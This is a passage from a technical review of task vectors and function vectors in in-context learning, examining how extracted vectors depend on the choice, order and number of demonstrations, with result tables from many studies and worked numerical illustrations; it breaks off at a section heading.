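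The vectors worked well for translating a document into French, sorting a headline into one of four topics, and turning a sentence into a command. They failed for sorting a banana, a pen and a shark by type, and for labelling the parts of speech in a sentence, although the model could do both when the demonstrations were in its prompt. Scores for format were consistently higher than scores for correctness, so a vector often conveyed the kind of answer to give but not how to find it.

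Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that longer answers need several vectors, so they had the model turn descriptions of cars into a short structured record with a colour, a city and a model name. Injecting an ordinary task vector at the arrow barely changed the probability of the right token at any of the six places they measured. They then injected a separate hidden state at each place in the record, taken from the matching place in the last demonstration. The average probability of the right colour rose from 0.02 to 0.61, of the right city from 0.55 to 0.93, and of the right model name from 0.39 to 0.83. In one case, a state taken just before the word "green" led the model to write "red", the correct colour for the new car, so these states did not simply contain the old answer.

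The comparison puts the ordinary vector at some disadvantage, because it is inserted only once, well before most of the tokens it has to influence. But in one prompt Tikhonov and colleagues also tried the arrow's hidden state at every later position, and it never produced the right next token. It is still unknown whether the states that do work are weighted sums over the demonstrations, because Wang and colleagues looked only at the token just before the answer.

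Even when the answer is one word, a fixed vector is also limited because it adds the same thing to every query. Kwon and colleagues replaced it with a linear map that computes the addition from the query's hidden state. Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, this improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier extraction methods. They designed the map to imitate the demonstrations' effect on each query, so the gain suggests that this effect varies between queries in ways that no single sum of demonstrations can reproduce.

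## How much does the vector change when other demonstrations are chosen?

Replacing a single demonstration can change a function vector's direction, as in the made-up example above. The usual test, however, is to replace the whole set with new demonstrations drawn at random, extract a second vector the same way, and compare the two.

In an early version of this test, Hendel and colleagues made 50 task vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each from a different set of demonstrations and a different dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and tends to keep near neighbours together. The vectors for each task formed their own cluster. Because t-SNE distorts distances, they also compared distances between the original vectors and found them smaller within a task than between tasks.

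Hendel and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations and the dummy query have little influence on the task vector. The distances support only the claim that changing the task moves the vector further than changing the demonstrations does. They did not report the accuracy of individual vectors, so some of the 50 may have worked much better than others.

### Why vectors in one cluster can have different effects

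Vectors for different tasks can form separate clusters even when the choice of demonstrations determines whether a vector works. Suppose the vectors for naming capitals lie around (10, 0) and those for naming languages around (0, 10), and each coordinate can vary by up to 2 in either direction depending on the demonstrations. Two vectors for the same task are then at most 5.7 apart, and two vectors for different tasks are at least 8.5 apart. But if the model names the capital only when the first coordinate is above 9, a vector at (11, 0) works and one at (8.5, 0) fails.

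A cluster may also reflect something other than the task, such as shared labels. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* fitted vectors by gradient descent instead of extracting them, five times for each of seven tasks. The five vectors for a task pointed in similar directions, but the vectors for two different inference tasks that share the labels "true" and "false" were also moderately similar in direction.

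A vector's direction is sometimes related to its effect. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) compared the function vectors of single prompts with the function vector of the whole task. In data sets of news topics and emotions, prompts that the model answered wrongly tended to have vectors less similar to the task's. Three multiple-choice data sets showed no clear difference. Even where the pattern appeared, the demonstrations may not have caused it, because a hard query could both shift the vector and lead to a wrong answer.

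The mix of classes in the demonstrations also affects the vector. When Li and colleagues made context vectors from demonstrations of one class at a time, the vectors for different classes were well separated in most tasks. A set of mostly positive film reviews would therefore probably give a different vector from a balanced set. Their main experiments always use the same number of demonstrations per class, so their results are likely to understate how much the vector changes when demonstrations are drawn without regard to class.

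### Accuracy over five random draws

Li and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds on Llama 2 (7B), drawing new demonstrations each time and testing on 500 queries per task. The table shows mean accuracy (%) and its spread, presumably a standard deviation, for three of the nine tasks: SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), EmoC (the emotion in a dialogue) and TREC (the type of answer a question asks for).

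| Method | SST-2 | EmoC | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or vector | 83.00 | 41.80 | 50.00 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 94.44 ± 1.44 | 75.48 ± 1.63 | 77.32 ± 4.41 |
| Task vector | 81.44 ± 4.73 | 44.64 ± 3.53 | 65.68 ± 1.93 |
| In-context vector | 86.28 ± 0.55 | 49.16 ± 1.24 | 63.84 ± 0.15 |
| Context vector | 87.68 ± 2.47 | 63.72 ± 1.37 | 78.56 ± 5.32 |

The choice of demonstrations can determine whether the task vector helps. On SST-2, the vector is slightly worse on average than no vector, but the spread across demonstration sets is three times the size of that loss, so some sets probably produce a vector that helps and others one that hurts. On EmoC, the average gain is 2.8 points and the spread is 3.5. On TREC, the average gain is almost 16 points, far larger than the spread.

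The in-context vector has by far the smallest spread, about 0.8 points on average over the nine tasks. Part of the reason is that it sometimes barely changes the output, so the results can't vary much. For news topics, Li and colleagues found that the best strength was 0.0001, and the vector then added only 2.2 points to the 70.2% that the model scored without it. A weak effect doesn't explain the small spread on TREC, however, where the vector added nearly 14 points with a spread of 0.15, less than one test query in 500. The in-context vector seems to be stable there, although less accurate than the context vector.

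Li and colleagues present the context vector as robust to the choice of demonstrations. The spreads on Llama 2 don't really bear this out, since they are about as large as those of ordinary prompting. Averaging the spreads over all tasks gives a different ranking for each model:

| Model | Demonstrations in the prompt | Task vector | Context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (seven tasks) | 6.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
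| GPT-J | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 3.8 | – | 2.2 |

Context vectors vary less than prompting on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, and more on GPT-J and Llama 2. The differences can be much larger on single tasks, such as TREC with GPT-J, where the context vector has a spread of 7.6 points and the task vector only 0.3.

Five draws are too few to settle such comparisons. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the one estimated from five values. For the task vector on SST-2, where the estimate is 4.73 points, the true value could then be between about 3 and 14 points. The averages over tasks are more reliable than the values for single tasks, but differences of less than a point between averages probably mean little.

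Accuracy also varied among the 20 sets of demonstrations that Kwon and colleagues drew for each method. Within each method, accuracy correlated with how well the vectors matched the prompt's effect, so sets with a closer match usually gave more correct answers.

All these draws keep the language and format of the prompts fixed. Changing those has a more visible effect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), function vectors from French prompts pushed the model towards French answers, while vectors for the same concepts from multiple-choice prompts made the model more likely to output an opening bracket.

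### The worst prompt out of twenty

Li and colleagues also deliberately looked for a bad set of demonstrations. They drew 20 groups of random examples in random order, tested each as an ordinary prompt on held-out data, and kept the group with the lowest accuracy. With this group, ordinary prompting's accuracy on the evaluation set fell about 7 points below its usual level. The accuracy of the context vector made from the same group fell by only about 0.5 points.

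This is good evidence that a bad prompt can still give a usable context vector, but much weaker evidence that context vectors are insensitive to the choice of demonstrations, because Li and colleagues selected the group for failing as a prompt. A fair comparison would also test the group with the worst context vector as a prompt.

A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. The worst of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. If $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the vector's accuracy over groups and $\rho$ is the correlation between a group's accuracy as a prompt and as a vector, the vector should lose about

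$$1.87\,\rho\,\sigma_v$$

The five seeds have a spread of 3.0 points, which makes the expected loss $5.6\rho$ points, so a loss of 0.5 points implies a correlation of only about 0.1. By the same calculation, the worst of the 20 context vectors would probably have been five or six points below average. The low loss may therefore mean that context vectors fail on different demonstration sets than prompts do, rather than that they rarely fail.

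The 20 groups of demonstrations differed in order as well as in content, so some of the 7 points may come from an unlucky order rather than the choice of examples. Order cannot affect a context vector, which further complicates the comparison.

The context vector also has the advantage of calibration, which for Llama 2 (7B) fits 128 numbers that can partly make up for a poor vector. Ordinary prompting and task vectors have no such step. To test whether the fitted numbers work only with the demonstrations used to fit them, Li and colleagues kept the numbers and replaced the context vector with ones from five groups of new demonstrations. Accuracy held up well. They repeated the test on an artificial task, labelling random strings, special characters and numbers as A, B and C. The context vector scored 86.5% with the demonstrations used for the fit and 86.4% with new ones, against 66.2% for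 ordinary prompting.

The calibrated numbers evidently also work with context vectors other than the one they were fitted with. The vector must still come from real context, because replacing it with random noise cut average accuracy on the nine tasks to 34.6%, well below the model's accuracy with no vector. So after calibration, one random set of demonstrations seems to be nearly as good as another on average, although the spread on the artificial task was still about five points.

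### Rotating the examples

If the vector depends on the set, an obvious response is to average over several prompts. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demonstrations*, argue that averaging over random demonstrations only partly removes the sensitivity. They propose a more systematic average. Given N labelled examples, they build N prompts, each with a different example as the query and the other N − 1 as demonstrations. If $o(p_n)$ is the combined output of a layer's attention heads at the last token of prompt $p_n$, the average is

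$$\bar o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} o(p_n)$$

Rotation makes each example the query exactly once, so the average doesn't depend on an arbitrary dummy query. But every prompt contains the same N inputs. With eight examples, a misleading one is a demonstration in seven of the eight prompts. Rotation therefore balances the roles of the chosen examples but doesn't correct for which examples were chosen.

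With eight examples on Llama 2-Chat (7B), the full method averaged 60.5% over six classification tasks, compared with 45.5% for function vectors and 22.5% for task vectors. It isn't clear from this comparison how much of the gain comes from rotation, because the method also cuts the averaged outputs into segments and uses reinforcement learning to decide where to inject them. Cai and colleagues train the reinforcement learning step on the same labelled examples, so it could help even with an ordinary average. A closer competitor, which also injects averaged head outputs at several places, scored 58.3%.

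### Training over many random sets

*LIVE* trains its vectors instead of extracting them, with the aim of finding one set for visual question answering that does not depend on any particular demonstrations. It used 8,000 question-answer pairs and, for each training query, drew 32 others at random as demonstrations. It adjusted one vector and one strength per layer until the model's output with the vectors and no demonstrations was close to its output with the 32 demonstrations in the prompt, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

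This works like averaging, though on the model's outputs instead of its activations. Let $P_Z$ be the model's distribution over answers to some query when the prompt contains the demonstrations $Z$. The single distribution $Q$ that is closest to all of these on average is their mean:

$$\arg\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Z\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_Z\,\Vert\,Q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_Z[P_Z]$$

If half of all demonstration sets give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, the target is the average, 0.7. A quirk of one set barely affects this target, but a bias shared by all the sets remains.

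For that reason, the training also rewards the correct answer directly. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about images, training on imitation alone reached 54.8% accuracy, training on correct answers alone reached 41.6%, and combining the two reached 58.5%. Ordinary prompting with 32 demonstrations reached 56.2%, and the best extracted vector, a task vector, reached 43.7%. Imitating many random sets of demonstrations therefore accounts for most of the improvement over extraction, and adding the correct answers raises accuracy above that of prompting.

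*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* leaves out the demonstrations and trains a vector only to make correct answers more probable. Injected at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 (8B), the trained vectors averaged 83.5% over seven data sets, while task vectors and function vectors both scored below 38%. Training on answers alone worked well here but badly in *LIVE*, perhaps because naming capitals or judging a review needs one fixed operation, while questions about images can require the model to count, recognise or read.

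*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) trains two vectors per task and adds them to the input embeddings, which represent the tokens before the first layer. The method outperforms both ordinary prompting and task vectors. One vector mainly sets the answer format, and together they mostly bring out answers the model could already produce.

### Generating a vector for each query

A fixed vector can also suit some queries better than others. In *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) train GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, to produce new vectors for each query. GPT-2 reads the query, and a linear map turns its final hidden state into one vector for each layer of the large model. Training changes GPT-2 and the map but not the large model. The system uses no demonstrations when it answers a query.

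On 20 tasks with Llama 3 (8B), this method averaged 62.1%, compared with 55.2% for prompting with 16 random demonstrations and 43.3% for the context vector. On five tasks missing from the training data, the adaptive vectors averaged 63.4%, compared with 56.4% for prompting with demonstrations that a search algorithm picked for each query. Kang and colleagues put an instruction before every query, so GPT-2 could presumably identify an unfamiliar task from the instruction.

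Retrieved demonstrations still worked better on mathematics, with 29.0% against 25.8%. Kang and colleagues suggest that a worked problem very similar to the query gives the model a procedure to copy. If they are right, a method that removes the influence of the particular example will also remove this benefit.

The adaptive vectors were not especially stable either. Their average accuracy had a spread of 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for random demonstrations, and their accuracy on language understanding had a spread of 5.0 points. Taking the demonstrations out of the prompt moves the problem of choosing examples to the training data, and Kang and colleagues warn that poorly chosen or biased data can cause unintended behaviour.

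### Choosing demonstrations for the vector

All of these methods try to make the choice of demonstrations matter less. Another approach is to choose better demonstrations, which researchers have studied a lot for ordinary prompting but very little for extracted vectors.

Two recent methods look for demonstrations that work well in a prompt. *PULSE* (2026) scores candidate demonstrations using internal features of the model, then picks them one at a time, lowering a candidate's score if it resembles one already in the prompt. *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models* (2026) estimates how much each candidate contributes by trying many random subsets, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If the correlation between good prompts and good vectors is as low as the test with 20 groups suggests, such methods may not help much with context vectors.

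The second approach would be easy to adapt by extracting a vector from each random subset and scoring the subset by injection accuracy. Where labelled test queries are scarce, the divergence that Kwon and colleagues propose could replace accuracy. They did not use it to select demonstrations, and a vector that faithfully copies a bad prompt also scores well, so it would work best among sets already known to be good prompts. The unequal weights that Wang and colleagues found also suggest leaving out ambiguous examples.

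Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with one correct answer. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* includes one test of a behaviour, in which the vector should make the model prefer short-term rewards. A language model rated the answers out of ten, and the trained vector scored higher than both extracted vectors and the prompt. The test doesn't measure how much an extracted vector's effect on behaviour varies with the demonstrations, because it only compares methods.

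For safety, the closest evidence comes from vectors computed by subtracting the model's average activations on requests it should answer from its average activations on requests it should refuse. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from 0.73 to 0.99 on Tülu 3 (8B) with 256 examples from each of seven safety data sets. A score of 1 means the vector could switch every response between refusal and compliance.

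## Does the order of the demonstrations matter?

For task vectors and function vectors, some of the variation between random draws of demonstrations may come from order alone. Researchers have studied order mostly in ordinary prompting, so ordinary prompting is the natural baseline.

### Order in ordinary prompting

Early results made order look very important. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, recount, Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that reordering the examples alone could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. *Order Matters* itself compares the effect of order with the effect of selection in 15 models, including GPT-5 nano. For each data set, the researchers drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set into ten orders, and measured the accuracy $a_{ij}$ of set $i$ in order $j$ on 500 test questions. They then took two averages of standard deviations:

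$$\sigma_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}_j(a_{ij}), \qquad \sigma_{\text{selection}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}_i(a_{ij})$$

The standard deviation was 0.0197 for order and 0.0225 for selection, or about 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points. At 2.0 points, the best of ten orders would typically beat the worst by about six points.

The two figures overlap, which probably makes selection look more important than it is. The researchers held the order fixed by sorting every set in the same way and applying the same permutation to each. But the third place in the prompt still holds a different example in every set, so the figure for selection includes any effect of a particular example being in a particular place. If the whole order effect were of this kind, the sets' accuracies, averaged over orders, would differ by only about $\sqrt{0.0225^2 - 0.0197^2}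 \approx 0.011$. The effect of selection alone is therefore probably between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

Which demonstrations were used mattered only 9% more than their order in classification, but 46% more on mathematics problems with free-form answers. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders on a development set was enough to find one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another, so there is no generally good order to build into an extraction recipe.

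*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that order had a fairly small effect in text classification and linear regression, where the standard deviation of the loss across orders was about 11% of the mean. Its authors expect order to matter more in mathematics with step-by-step solutions.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested this with demonstrations that include the reasoning behind each answer. They put the same demonstrations into five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. In classification it fell as they added demonstrations, and on reasoning tasks it rose. They later repeated the reasoning experiments with newly sampled demonstrations, which gave these standard deviations in percentage points:

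| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 (geometry) or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (14B), geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Qwen3 (8B), number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3 (14B), number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Only the first row rises steadily, and with five orders per cell, even an increase from 0.83 to 1.58 could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that adding examples doesn't reliably make order irrelevant on reasoning tasks, although it seems to in classification.

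Chung and colleagues have better evidence that order matters on these tasks. They arranged the same demonstrations in two ways, one where the content changed gradually from each example to the next and one where it changed abruptly. The gradual order scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.7 points. So the effect of a demonstration may depend on its neighbours as well as its distance from the query, and a single weight per position cannot represent that dependence on neighbours.

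### All 24 orders of four demonstrations

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, tested all 24 orders of four demonstrations in Llama 2 (7B) on a task that pairs people's names with sports. For each order, Kim copied an activation from the prompt into another run and measured the probability that the model would then name a sport. The average was 98.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points and a range from 90.7% to 99.4%.

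Kim replaced the last token's output from a feed-forward layer at least three quarters of the way through the model. This activation was neither a task vector nor a function vector, so the result is weaker evidence that order doesn't matter than it appears.

Kim's measure is also more lenient than injection accuracy. It adds up the probabilities of a list of words from the right category, so any sport on the list counts, even if it's the wrong one for that name. The result therefore concerns the kind of answer the model gives, and order could still affect whether the answer is correct.

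Even so, one order gave a result 7.7 points below the mean, the lowest of the 24, and it alone accounts for about four fifths of the variance. The other 23 must have given almost identical results. For this task, a random order would nearly always be fine, with a small chance of a noticeably worse result.

Kim also tested 24 orders of the demonstrations for each of eight types of task, and reports that recent demonstrations had a 43% stronger effect on tasks for which the model had little prior knowledge, such as arbitrary pairs of letters and numbers. The evidence for this is weak, because Kim gives a p-value of 0.033 for a correlation of −0.494, which across eight tasks would have a p-value of about 0.2. The finding is still plausible, since a model that has already learned the capitals of countries needs less information from its prompt.

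Kim attributes 72.7% of another set of errors to "recency bias". That label covers any answer copied from the wrong demonstration, wherever that demonstration was in the prompt, so the figure is not evidence about the effect of order.

### One bad demonstration in different places

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, corrupted a single demonstration and varied its position. Their default model was DeepSeek-Coder (7B), and their tasks included giving the next letter of the alphabet and turning a letter into a capital. They recorded the hidden state at the final arrow for many prompts per task, and compared the spread within each task to the distance between tasks. For tasks $t$ and $t'$, the ratio is

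$$\frac{\operatorname{var}_t + \operatorname{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t - \bar h_{t'} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the mean hidden state for task $t$, and $\operatorname{var}_t$ is the average squared distance of the states from that mean. They combined this ratio over all pairs of tasks. A high value means the states within a task are spread out relative to the distances between tasks.

The later the corrupted demonstration came, the more this ratio rose and the more accuracy fell. Accuracy was measured with ordinary prompting, so it doesn't show how much worse an injected vector would perform. But Hendel and colleagues read their task vector at the final arrow, so the extra scatter does apply to task vectors.

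Jiang and colleagues then measured the same ratio at the arrow of every demonstration in the prompt. An error raised the ratio most at the next demonstration. The increase shrank as more correct demonstrations followed, so correct examples can partly offset an earlier error. An error in the last demonstration can't be offset this way because no demonstrations follow it.

Late errors did more harm than early ones, even though the model had already seen several correct examples that contradicted them, whereas nothing before a wrong first example shows that it is wrong. If models use earlier examples to discount late errors, the benefit was evidently too small here to make up for the lack of later examples.

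The function-vector heads in Gemma 2 showed no recency bias on ordinary prompts with ten demonstrations, so repair might also explain why late errors can do more harm even without extra attention to late positions. But the finding about late errors comes from DeepSeek-Coder on different tasks, and that model may simply give more weight to recent examples.

### Why correct examples can hide the effect of position

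Kim's stable result and Jiang and colleagues' strong position effect are compatible. Suppose a vector is a weighted sum of four demonstrations, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from first to last, and each correct demonstration contributes 4 to the task coordinate. The sum is then 4.0 in all 24 orders, although the last place has four times the weight of the first. Now replace one demonstration with a wrong one that contributes −4:

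| Place of the wrong demonstration | Number of orders | Task coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3.2 |
| Second | 6 | 2.4 |
| Third | 6 | 1.6 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0.8 |

The weights are the same as before, but now they affect the result. A test that uses only correct, interchangeable demonstrations cannot detect unequal weights, no matter how many orders it includes.

*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a left-to-right model on synthetic logistic regression and found that its predictions barely changed across ten reorderings of the 20 examples in its context. Interchangeable examples may also help explain this result, which the architecture does not guarantee.

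In many real tasks, even correct examples are not interchangeable. A positive and a negative film review have different labels, and two geometry problems may need different methods. Order should therefore matter more for vectors from classification or reasoning prompts than for those from lists of capitals, but neither Kim nor Jiang and colleagues tested this with injected vectors.

### Taking order out of the vector

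The surest way to remove the effect of order is to put each demonstration in its own prompt, as the recipes for context vectors and in-context vectors do. But the model then can't use one demonstration to interpret another, which would help when some of them are ambiguous. Li and colleagues, who proposed the context vector, also ran a shuffling test, but it scrambles the words within a demonstration, so it doesn't show whether the order of demonstrations matters.

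Task vectors and function vectors inherit order from their prompts. For these, one can keep the same K demonstrations, shuffle them into a new random order in each of N prompts, and average. If $v_k$ is the contribution of demonstration $k$, $w_i$ the weight of position $i$, and $\pi_n(i)$ the demonstration in position $i$ of prompt $n$, then for large N

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, v_{\pi_n(i)} \;\approx\; \bar w \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k, \qquad \bar w = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i$$

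Averaging over many orders puts each demonstration in each position about equally often, so all of them get about the same weight. In the five-example past-tense prompts of Wang and colleagues, the position weights ranged from 0.16 to 0.32. A demonstration's weight would therefore vary by about 0.05 around its mean from one order to the next, but by only about 0.005 in an average over 100 orders.

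The formula treats $v_k$ as fixed, whereas in a real prompt it changes with the demonstrations that come before it. Shuffling averages over these differences too, but it doesn't give the same vector as separate runs, because for any two demonstrations, each comes second in half of all orders, where its representation can include information from the first.

Shuffling doesn't remove a wrong demonstration either. In the example with four demonstrations, averaging over all orders gives a task coordinate of 2.0, which is better than the 0.8 from the worst orders but worse than the 3.2 from the best.

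When each extraction prompt contains a new random sample of demonstrations in random order, as is usual for function vectors, averaging over the prompts averages out the effects of order. This doesn't work if all the prompts share an arrangement. For example, if every prompt lists negative reviews first and positive ones last, using more prompts only gives a more precise estimate of a vector biased by that order.

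### Order and a vector of output scores

Li and Wang (2026), in *DeCoVec*, also call their vector a task vector, but it isn't made of hidden activations. At each step $t$ of the answer, they take the scores that the model gives to every possible next token, once with demonstrations in the prompt ($z_{\text{icl}}^t$) and once without ($z_{\text{zs}}^t$). The vector is the difference, which they multiply by a strength $\lambda$ and add to the scores $z_{\text{de}}^t$ from a prompt that also has demonstrations:

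$$v^t = z_{\text{icl}}^t - z_{\text{zs}}^t, \qquad \tilde z^t = z_{\text{de}}^t + \lambda v^t$$

The vector changes with every query and token, and it supplements the demonstrations, which stay in the prompt. Their order can therefore affect the result through both the vector and the prompt.

Li and Wang tested three orders on Qwen2 (7B): the original, the reverse and a random one. They chose demonstrations either by similarity of meaning to the query or by shared words, and used one benchmark of truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics. The vector raised accuracy in 17 of 18 cases, and they describe it as robust to order. The gap between the best and worst order, in percentage points, gives a less favourable picture:

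| How they chose demonstrations, and benchmark | Prompt alone | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning, TruthfulQA | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Similar meaning, Math-500 | 5.86 | 1.17 |
| Similar meaning, AQUA-RAT | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| Shared words, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Shared words, Math-500 | 1.95 | 3.12 |
| Shared words, AQUA-RAT | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The gap shrank in two cases, grew in three and stayed the same in one. The largest improvement came where order had mattered most, with accuracy in the worst order rising from 43.4% to 50.0%. Most of the other changes amount to a few questions, since each mathematics test has only about 250. So the vector helps in almost any order, but it doesn't reliably make the order matter less.

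## How many demonstrations and how many prompts are enough?

Extracting a vector requires choosing how many demonstrations to put in each prompt (K) and how many prompts to average (N). Increasing K and increasing N reduce different errors. Averaging more prompts makes the vector depend less on which examples each prompt happened to contain. But if prompts with five demonstrations all leave the model somewhat uncertain about the task, averaging a thousand of them will not reduce that uncertainty.

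### Bias and random variation

Jiang and colleagues separate these errors with a simple decomposition. Let $h_i(K)$ be the hidden state at the final arrow of prompt $i$, and let $\mu(K)$ be its average over many prompts with K demonstrations each. Let $\mu(\infty)$ be the value this average would approach if prompts could be arbitrarily long. Then

$$h_i(K) = \underbrace{\mu(\infty)}_{\text{ideal vector}} + \underbrace{\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{h_i(K) - \mu(K)}_{\text{random variation}}$$

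This is true by definition, since the extra terms cancel. How fast the bias and the variation shrink is an empirical question. With no demonstrations, the prompt contains only the query, so two tasks with the same query give the same vector, which reflects what the model does by default. The bias is what remains of that default when the prompt has K demonstrations.

Jiang and colleagues used five letter tasks (copy a letter, capitalise it, or give the previous letter, the next one or the one after that) and five list tasks, such as giving a list's first item or its length. They ran 100 prompts per task, each with 15 demonstrations except when they varied the number of demonstrations, K. In the letter tasks, every prompt had the same query, so the prompts differed only in their demonstrations.

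They chose a layer using task-distance normalized variance (TDNV), the ratio from the section on order that compares the spread within tasks to the distance between them. For two tasks that each have a variance of 4 and whose means are 10 apart, each term is (4 + 4)/(2 × 10²) = 0.04. In DeepSeek-Coder, the ratio fell through the early layers and rose in the later ones, where the hidden state increasingly reflects the answer to the particular query. Injection accuracy peaked at the layer where the ratio was lowest. The ratio followed the same U shape in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and even Mamba, which has no attention, but it was flat in a model with random weights.

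At the layer with the lowest ratio, the variance and the length of the bias both fell roughly as 1/K. The variance is an average squared distance, so it should be compared with the squared bias, which falls roughly as 1/K². Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore cuts the squared bias to about a quarter and the variance to about half. The distance between tasks stops growing when K is large, so the TDNV also falls roughly as 1/K.

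These rates come from very simple tasks, and the small alphabet may make them look better than they are. If no prompt repeats a demonstration, two prompts that each use 15 of the 26 letters share about nine on average, and longer prompts share more. Some of the fall in variance may come from this overlap. The ideal vector is also extrapolated, because no prompt can hold infinitely many examples, so the bias is hardest to measure where it is small.

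### Where the rates could come from

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the same rates hold in a model with a single attention layer and no softmax. Each demonstration is one vector, drawn independently from the same distribution. Demonstration $i$ contributes $a_i$, which is its value multiplied by a score for how well its key matches the attention query. The query at the end of the prompt contributes $a_q$ in the same way, and the layer takes the average:

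$$h'(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\Big(a_q + \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\Big)$$

The expected output is then a mixture of the default and the ideal:

$$\mathbb{E}[h'(K)] = \frac{1}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}[h'(0)] + \frac{K}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}[h'(\infty)]$$

In this model, the default is one item in an average of K + 1, so K demonstrations dilute the bias to exactly 1/(K + 1) of its value without demonstrations. Five demonstrations leave a sixth of the bias, and 20 leave a twenty-first.

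The variance depends on the demonstrations being independent. If each contribution has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average of K contributions is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\big[1 + (K-1)\rho\big]$$

With $\rho = 0$ the variance is $\sigma^2/K$, so 20 demonstrations reduce it to 5% of $\sigma^2$. With $\rho = 0.2$ they reduce it only to 24%, and no number of demonstrations gets it below 20%. Such a correlation could arise if one prompt contains mostly European capitals and another mostly Asian ones. Copies of the same example have a correlation of one, so they don't reduce the variance. Consistent with this, repeating examples in DeepSeek-Coder left accuracy and the TDNV largely unchanged.

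The proof also requires a fixed query, an assumption missing from the theorem's statement. Every $a_i$ includes a match with the query, so changing the query shifts all K contributions together, and a longer prompt cannot average out that shift. The letter tasks meet this condition, but the usual recipe for function vectors does not, because it uses a new query in each prompt.

Real models break the independence assumption in another way. Wang and colleagues found that attention to a demonstration depends on how informative the others are, so their contributions interact even when the demonstrations themselves are independent. The theorem makes the rates in DeepSeek-Coder plausible, but it doesn't guarantee them for other models or tasks.

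If the theorem held exactly, there would also be a cheap way to correct the bias. Subtracting the default from the average vector gives

$$\mu(K) - \mu(0) = \frac{K}{K+1}\big[\mu(\infty) - \mu(0)\big]$$

so the difference has the right direction for any K and is only too short. With five demonstrations, multiplying it by 1.2 would restore the full length, although it would also enlarge the random variation by the same factor. The plots from DeepSeek-Coder are at least compatible with this, since each task's vectors moved in a consistent direction as K grew. It could mean that K matters less for methods with an adjustable strength than for task vectors, which replace the hidden state outright and have no strength to adjust.

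### Longer prompts or more prompts

Averaging over N prompts divides the variance by N and leaves the bias as it was. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the squared bias is $100/K^2$ and the variance of the averaged vector is $100/(KN)$, with all the variation due to the demonstrations. Each row of the table uses 500 demonstrations in total:

| K | N | Squared bias | Variance | Total | Total if queries add 25/N |
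|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 2.74 |

The variance is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of demonstrations. Adding prompts cannot make up for having too few demonstrations in each one. With five demonstrations per prompt, even infinitely many prompts would only reduce the total error from 4.2 to 4, while 25 prompts with 20 demonstrations each reduce it to 0.45.

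The last column adds variation due to the query. This variation shrinks as N grows, because each prompt has its own query, but it doesn't necessarily shrink as K grows. If it contributes 25/N, ten very long prompts do worse than 25 moderately long ones, and the best choice for 500 demonstrations is about 16 per prompt.

With the invented numbers and no query variation, the standard function-vector recipe of 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0.1. Doubling the number of prompts would lower their sum from 1.1 to 1.05, while doubling the demonstrations per prompt would lower it to 0.3. But if the variance were a hundred times larger, it would make up most of the error, and doubling the prompts or the demonstrations would help about equally. Finding out which error is larger requires measurements on the task at hand.

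GPU memory also limits prompt length. When Li and colleagues tested a task with 14 classes, they could fit only one example per class.

### Accuracy as the number of demonstrations grows

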